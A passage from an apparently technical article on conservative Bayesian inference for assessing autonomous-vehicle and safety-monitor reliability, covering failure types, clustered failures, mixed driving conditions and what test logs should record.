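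Approval requires an accurate estimate of absolute risk, and a robot doesn't provide one by staying within its limit at every check. At each check, the chain-cleaning robot applies its 5% limit only to the rest of the mission and leaves out the risk it has already taken. If two failed attempts each carried a 2% risk of damage and the robot then accepts a plan with a 5% risk, the total risk for that mission is about 9%. Even if the total risk stayed at 5% per mission, a robot that ran 20 missions would have a 64% chance of causing serious damage at least once.

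An assessor deciding whether to approve the robot should therefore calculate the risk of the whole mission from the start, including every retry the software might allow. The checks during the mission can still count in the robot's favour, as an extra layer of protection separate from the main planner. But like any other safety subsystem, they need evidence that they work, for example from trials in which engineers change the conditions without warning and record how often the robot detects the change in time.

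## Errors from missing detail, dependent failures and mixed driving conditions

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) protects against a badly chosen prior, but it still relies on a model of how failures occur. Most of the calculations so far treat all failures as alike, assume that trials are independent and use one average failure rate for all driving conditions. If any of these simplifications is wrong, a result calculated as the worst case can still be too optimistic.

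### When the log doesn't show the type of failure

The monitor that Salako and Muhammad study can fail in two ways. It raises a false alarm if it overrides a safe manoeuvre, and it misses a hazard if it allows a dangerous one. Let a be the probability that the next decision is a false alarm and m the probability that it is a missed hazard, so the failure rate is a + m. For a log with A false alarms and M missed hazards in n decisions, the likelihood is

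a^A × m^M × (1 − a − m)^(n − A − M)

If the log gives only the total number of failures, k, the assessor has to use

(a + m)^k × (1 − a − m)^(n − k)

If there are no failures, both expressions become (1 − a − m)^n, so knowing the failure types makes no difference. Salako and Muhammad reuse the numbers from the car example, with decisions in place of miles. With either log, an assessor who is 90% confident that the system meets the engineering goal again needs 69 million failure-free decisions to support the same claim.

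If the monitor raises one false alarm, the typed likelihood is a × (1 − a − m)^(n − 1), and the worst prior makes this as small as possible for a monitor that meets its goal. If the assessor has stated a floor only for the total failure rate, a can be zero. The worst prior can then place all of the 90% on monitors that never raise false alarms, and one false alarm rules them all out. The worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there however many correct decisions follow. An assessor with the untyped log would never notice this, because a + m can't be zero.

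The result is less extreme if the assessor can justify a separate floor for the probability of each failure type, such as 10⁻¹⁵. The worst monitor that meets its goal then has a false-alarm probability at the floor and a missed-hazard probability equal to the rest of ε. This makes the observed false alarm very unlikely, because the monitor hardly ever raises one. It also makes the long run of correct decisions less likely, because the total failure probability is as high as the goal allows. The untyped model has only one failure probability to vary, so it can't make both observations as unlikely at once.

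With separate floors, the total number of decisions needed after one failure is

n ≈ {ln(p/floor) + ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)]} / (p − ε)

The table compares how many more decisions are needed to restore 95% confidence under Salako and Muhammad's assumptions. In each row, p is the lowest bound that the assessor could claim just before the failure.

| Failure-free decisions before the failure | Claimed bound p | Further decisions, types ignored | Further decisions, types modelled |
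|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 100 × ε | 1.42 billion | 1.50 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.7 × ε | 56 billion | 160 billion |
| 900 billion | 1.008 × ε | 9 billion | 14 trillion |

The last row is the case in which Salako and Muhammad report a difference of three orders of magnitude, but that difference applies only to a claim within 1% of the engineering goal. In the more practical case of a claim 100 times weaker than the goal, modelling the types adds about 6%. The zero-confidence result matters more because it applies after a test of any length.

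An assessor who uses separate floors needs evidence for each. Salako and Muhammad cite research that found recurring errors of both kinds in pedestrian detectors. An assessor can also calculate a floor from how often each situation occurs. If one decision in 10,000 requires intervention, and comparable monitors miss at least one in 1,000 of those, the floor for missed hazards is one in 10 million decisions.

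An assessor mainly concerned about crashes could count only missed hazards as failures. The record with one false alarm is then failure-free, and the basic theorem applies to m alone. False alarms would need a separate claim. Both claims require a log that distinguishes missed hazards from false alarms.

### Taking the minimum over the possible types

If nobody recorded the types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split of the k failures and reporting the lowest result.

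This is safe because the untyped likelihood is a sum of typed ones. For a single failure,

(a + m) × (1 − a − m)^(n − 1) = a × (1 − a − m)^(n − 1) + m × (1 − a − m)^(n − 1)

For any given prior, the confidence from the untyped log is therefore a weighted average of the confidence after a false alarm and the confidence after a missed hazard, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Similarly, the confidence after k failures can't be lower than the smallest value among the k + 1 possible splits between false alarms and missed hazards.

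For example, suppose the goal is 1 failure in 10,000 decisions with 90% prior confidence, the claim is 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and each type has a floor of one in a million. After two failures, the monitor needs this many decisions in total:

| What the assessor knows | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| One failure of each type | 13,200 |
| Two failures of the same type | 16,200 |
| Types unknown, ignored in the model | 13,200 |
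| Types unknown, minimum over all splits | 16,200 |

If there was really one failure of each type, the missing detail means the assessor needs 3,000 more decisions. Without separate floors, the minimum is zero after any failure, so the method only helps an assessor who can justify those floors.

### When failures come in clusters

A car that makes one mistake in thick fog may make several more before the fog clears. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such clusters with two numbers: the failure rate x, and the probability λ that a trial fails if the previous one failed. Trials are independent if λ = x. If λ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes. The chance of n trials without a failure is

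(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If λ is 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and bursts start about a tenth as often as failures would occur if trials were independent. The classical test for a bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 3,000.

In the extreme case, λ = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − x. A system that fails on 1 trial in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, because its first success guarantees all the others. A test conducted entirely in easy, unchanging conditions comes close to this case.

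An assessor may think that trials are probably independent but not be sure. Let δ be the prior probability that failures cluster. As long as δ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst prior puts all of it on systems that just fail the claim and have λ = 1. The confidence after n failure-free trials is then very nearly

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − p)^n + δ(1 − p)]

This simplifies a result from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The last term doesn't shrink as n grows, so further trials can't remove the doubt about clustering. For an agricultural vehicle with a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles, 90% prior confidence and a claim of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

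| Failure-free miles | No doubt about independence | δ = 1% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 2,000 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 50,000 | Practically 100% | 38% | 11% |

The confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. As in the "too good to be true" effect for software updates, a vehicle that just meets its goal would hardly ever drive 50,000 miles without a failure, while the bad vehicle with perfectly clustered failures has a 99.9% chance of doing so.

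A full prior delays the fall in confidence but doesn't prevent it. It allows for the possibility that the vehicle is much better than its goal, which CBI ignores because the assessor hasn't stated how likely it is. In the first of their two papers, Salako and Zhao tried three full priors for a nuclear protection system, with a 5% probability of clustering, and confidence eventually fell in all three cases. This happens because only better and better systems remain plausible as the clean record grows, and the prior gives them less and less probability.

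The decline stops if the system may have no faults, as a simple safety subsystem might, because a fault-free system always passes. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and δ at 5%, the confidence levels off at about 93%.

Doubt about independence also limits which claims are possible. If δ is above about θ(1 − c)/c, an assessor can't reach confidence c, however long the test. With θ at 90%, the limit on δ is 4.7% for a 95% claim and 0.9% for a 99% claim. Salako and Zhao give an example with 100,000 failure-free tests and an engineering goal of 1 in 100,000. If the tests are certainly independent, the bound at 99% confidence is about 1 in 21,000. If they have about a third of a percent chance of clustering, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

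A few failures can help in the long run. Under perfect clustering, trials either all succeed or all fail, so a record that contains both outcomes rules it out. Enough later successes can then bring the confidence close to 100%. Each failure greatly increases the number of trials needed, however, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor thought clustering at least as probable as meeting the goal, isolated failures leave a worst-case confidence of zero, because all the systems in the prior that meet the goal could have been perfectly clustered ones, which the mixed record has ruled out.

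Successes and failures could alternate more often than expected by chance if testers mix very hard cases with easy ones. This possibility hardly matters when nothing has failed, because a long run without failures is strong evidence against it.

Salako and Muhammad find the same rise and fall in a model where each decision is correct, a false alarm or a missed hazard, with probabilities that depend on the last outcome. In their example, the claim is 1 failure in 100 and the goal is 1 in 10,000. The model that assumes independence gives the highest confidence throughout. The other models give similar confidence for longer when the assessor has more confidence in the goal and in independence.

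### Reducing the doubt about clustering

Perfect clustering is an extreme assumption for a vehicle that has driven on many days and many routes. The assessor can replace it with a limit on λ, if there is evidence for one. Suppose earlier versions of the agricultural vehicle failed in bursts averaging no more than two failures, so λ is at most 0.5. With δ at 5%, the vehicle then needs about 1,220 failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence. It would need 830 if independence were certain, and no number of failure-free miles would be enough without a limit on λ.

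Choosing a larger unit also helps. Hundreds of decisions during one approach to a junction may depend on the same lighting and parked van, so an assessor could count the whole approach as one trial. This reduces n but makes the trials closer to independent.

Salako and Zhao mention that an unreliable system may also seem to succeed every time because the tests are too easy or because the procedure that checks the answers misses failures. Engineers can check whether the tests are too easy by comparing the test conditions with the operational profile. They can test the checking procedure by inserting known failures into the log and counting how many it finds.

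The two-number model keeps λ constant, so it can't represent seasonal weather or a software update that changes how failures cluster.

### When accident-free driving makes the forecast worse

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, challenges the use of a single accident rate. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a car drives in five conditions. As in his method for fleets, the accident rates and the shares of miles have separate priors. The prior for the shares carries as much weight as 100 miles of observation. Five cars then drive 500 miles in total without an accident:

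| Condition | Miles driven | Expected share of miles, before and after | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 10%, 23% | 6.6, 4.7 |
| 2 | 123 | 10%, 22% | 2.5, 2.2 |
| 3 | 109 | 40%, 25% | 1.3, 1.2 |
| 4 | 76 | 30%, 18% | 2.0, 1.9 |
| 5 | 65 | 10%, 13% | 2.5, 2.1 |
| All | 500 | 100%, 100% | 2.29, 2.45 |

The expected accident rate fell in every condition, but the overall expected rate rose by 7% because the assessor now expects more driving in condition 1, the most dangerous one. The cars had spent far more time in that condition than expected. A model with a single rate can't show this increase because it treats all miles alike, so 500 miles without an accident can only lower its predicted rate.

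Whether the worse forecast is right depends on why the cars drove where they did. If customers chose the routes, the new shares are good evidence about future use. If engineers sent the cars into condition 1 to test them, the miles don't show how often customers will drive in it. With the original shares and the updated accident rates, the overall rate is 1.95 accidents per 1,000 miles, 15% lower than before the test.

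Popov also calculated the confidence in three bounds after the 500 miles. The last column contains corrected CBI values:

| Bound on accidents per 1,000 miles | Prior | Single rate, full prior | Separate conditions | CBI, Popov's figure | CBI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 36.1% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 76.3% | 92.6% | 82.1% |

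Popov's CBI figures for the two higher bounds can't be worst cases. For the bound of 3, his CBI figure is higher than the one from the full prior, although that prior fits the same statement. He put too much probability on low rates. For the bound of 2, he placed the whole 41.2% at a rate of 1 per 1,000 miles, but his prior gives only 2.8% to rates that low. If the assessor states only the probability that the claimed bound holds, the worst prior puts all its probability just below or just above that bound. Accident-free driving is then about equally likely on either side of the bound, so it leaves the confidence unchanged.

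Popov's main conclusion still holds after the correction. For all three bounds, CBI with a single rate gives more confidence than the model with separate conditions.

Popov (2026) has the opposite complaint about records that contain accidents. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, he describes CBI as too brittle for practical use after even one or two accidents. With two accidents in the 500 miles, CBI gives a confidence of about 3 in 100,000 for the bound of 2, while the model with separate conditions gives 34%. This is the same sensitivity that gave a first fatality such a large effect in the car example, and much of it again comes from a very low floor.

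### What the CBI guarantee covers

Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI guarantees the worst result only among priors that fit the same statements, with the same likelihood and data. Popov's model with separate conditions uses a different likelihood and more detailed data, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A CBI calculation that included the driving conditions would have been conservative compared with Popov's. Similarly, in Salako and Muhammad's own results for false alarms and missed hazards, the calculation that doesn't separate the two types is a correct worst case for its own model but not for the model that separates them.

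The reply is correct, but "conservative" sounds like a statement about the car, and a regulator who reads "at least 95% confidence" may not realise that the figure assumes one accident rate for all conditions. An assessor should state the model together with the result and, where the data allow, repeat the calculation with a more detailed model. Salako and Zhao recommend this stepwise check for any doubtful assumption. The more detailed model should contain the simple one as a special case, so that any difference in the results comes from the assumption in question.

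A cautious way to handle mixed driving conditions is to apply CBI to each condition separately. Suppose there are five conditions, and the assessor wants to claim at most 1 failure in 1,000 miles in each. With 99% confidence in each claim, the chance that any of the five is wrong is at most 5%. If the assessor has 90% prior confidence in a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles for each condition and treats the conditions as independent, the vehicle needs about 2,660 failure-free miles in each, or 13,300 in all. A calculation that uses a single failure rate for all conditions needs about 830 miles for 95% confidence.

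The extra miles support a claim that holds for any mix of the five conditions, but rare conditions take a long time to test. If heavy rain makes up 1% of driving, collecting 2,660 miles in heavy rain takes about 266,000 miles of ordinary driving, unless the engineers seek out rain.

Treating the conditions as independent is doubtful, because it implies that a million good miles in light rain provide no evidence about heavy rain. Under the single-rate model, by contrast, a mile in any condition is equally good evidence for all of them. Popov acknowledges that the conditions are probably partly dependent, since one software fault can cause accidents in several of them, but he leaves modelling that dependence to future work.

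### What a log should record

Salako and Muhammad describe a log with one entry for each decision the monitor makes. Each entry records the software version, the driving conditions, the data the monitor received and the monitor's answer. Someone then works out the correct answer using a rule that engineers fixed in advance and that doesn't depend on the monitor's output.

Missed hazards are easier to identify than false alarms. If the monitor allowed a manoeuvre and no later intervention changed the outcome, the recording shows whether the manoeuvre was safe. If the monitor intervened, its braking changed what happened next, so a safe outcome doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Engineers must use data from before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted. The count of false alarms therefore depends partly on the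 quality of the simulation, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't allow for labelling mistakes.

In the example, the assessor then selects the entries for one set of conditions, such as daytime driving in dry weather at urban junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one software version. The selection contains 50,000 decisions, of which 2 are false alarms, 2 are missed hazards and 49,996 are correct. If the failure types had been lost, the assessor would have to consider five possible splits of the four failures between false alarms and missed hazards.

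Each of the checks in this section needs a different part of the log:

| Check | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| Types of failure | Separate counts of false alarms and missed hazards |
| Clustering | Number of trials, number of failures, how many failures directly followed another, and whether the first and last trials failed |
| Driving conditions | Miles and accidents in each condition, including uneventful miles |
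| Purpose of the driving | Whether customers or test engineers chose the route |

Outsiders can't do most of these checks if a company publishes only totals. Even monthly totals, like California's for disengagements, don't show the order of events within a month. They were good enough for forecasting Waymo's next disengagement, but they wouldn't show that several had happened on the same foggy morning.
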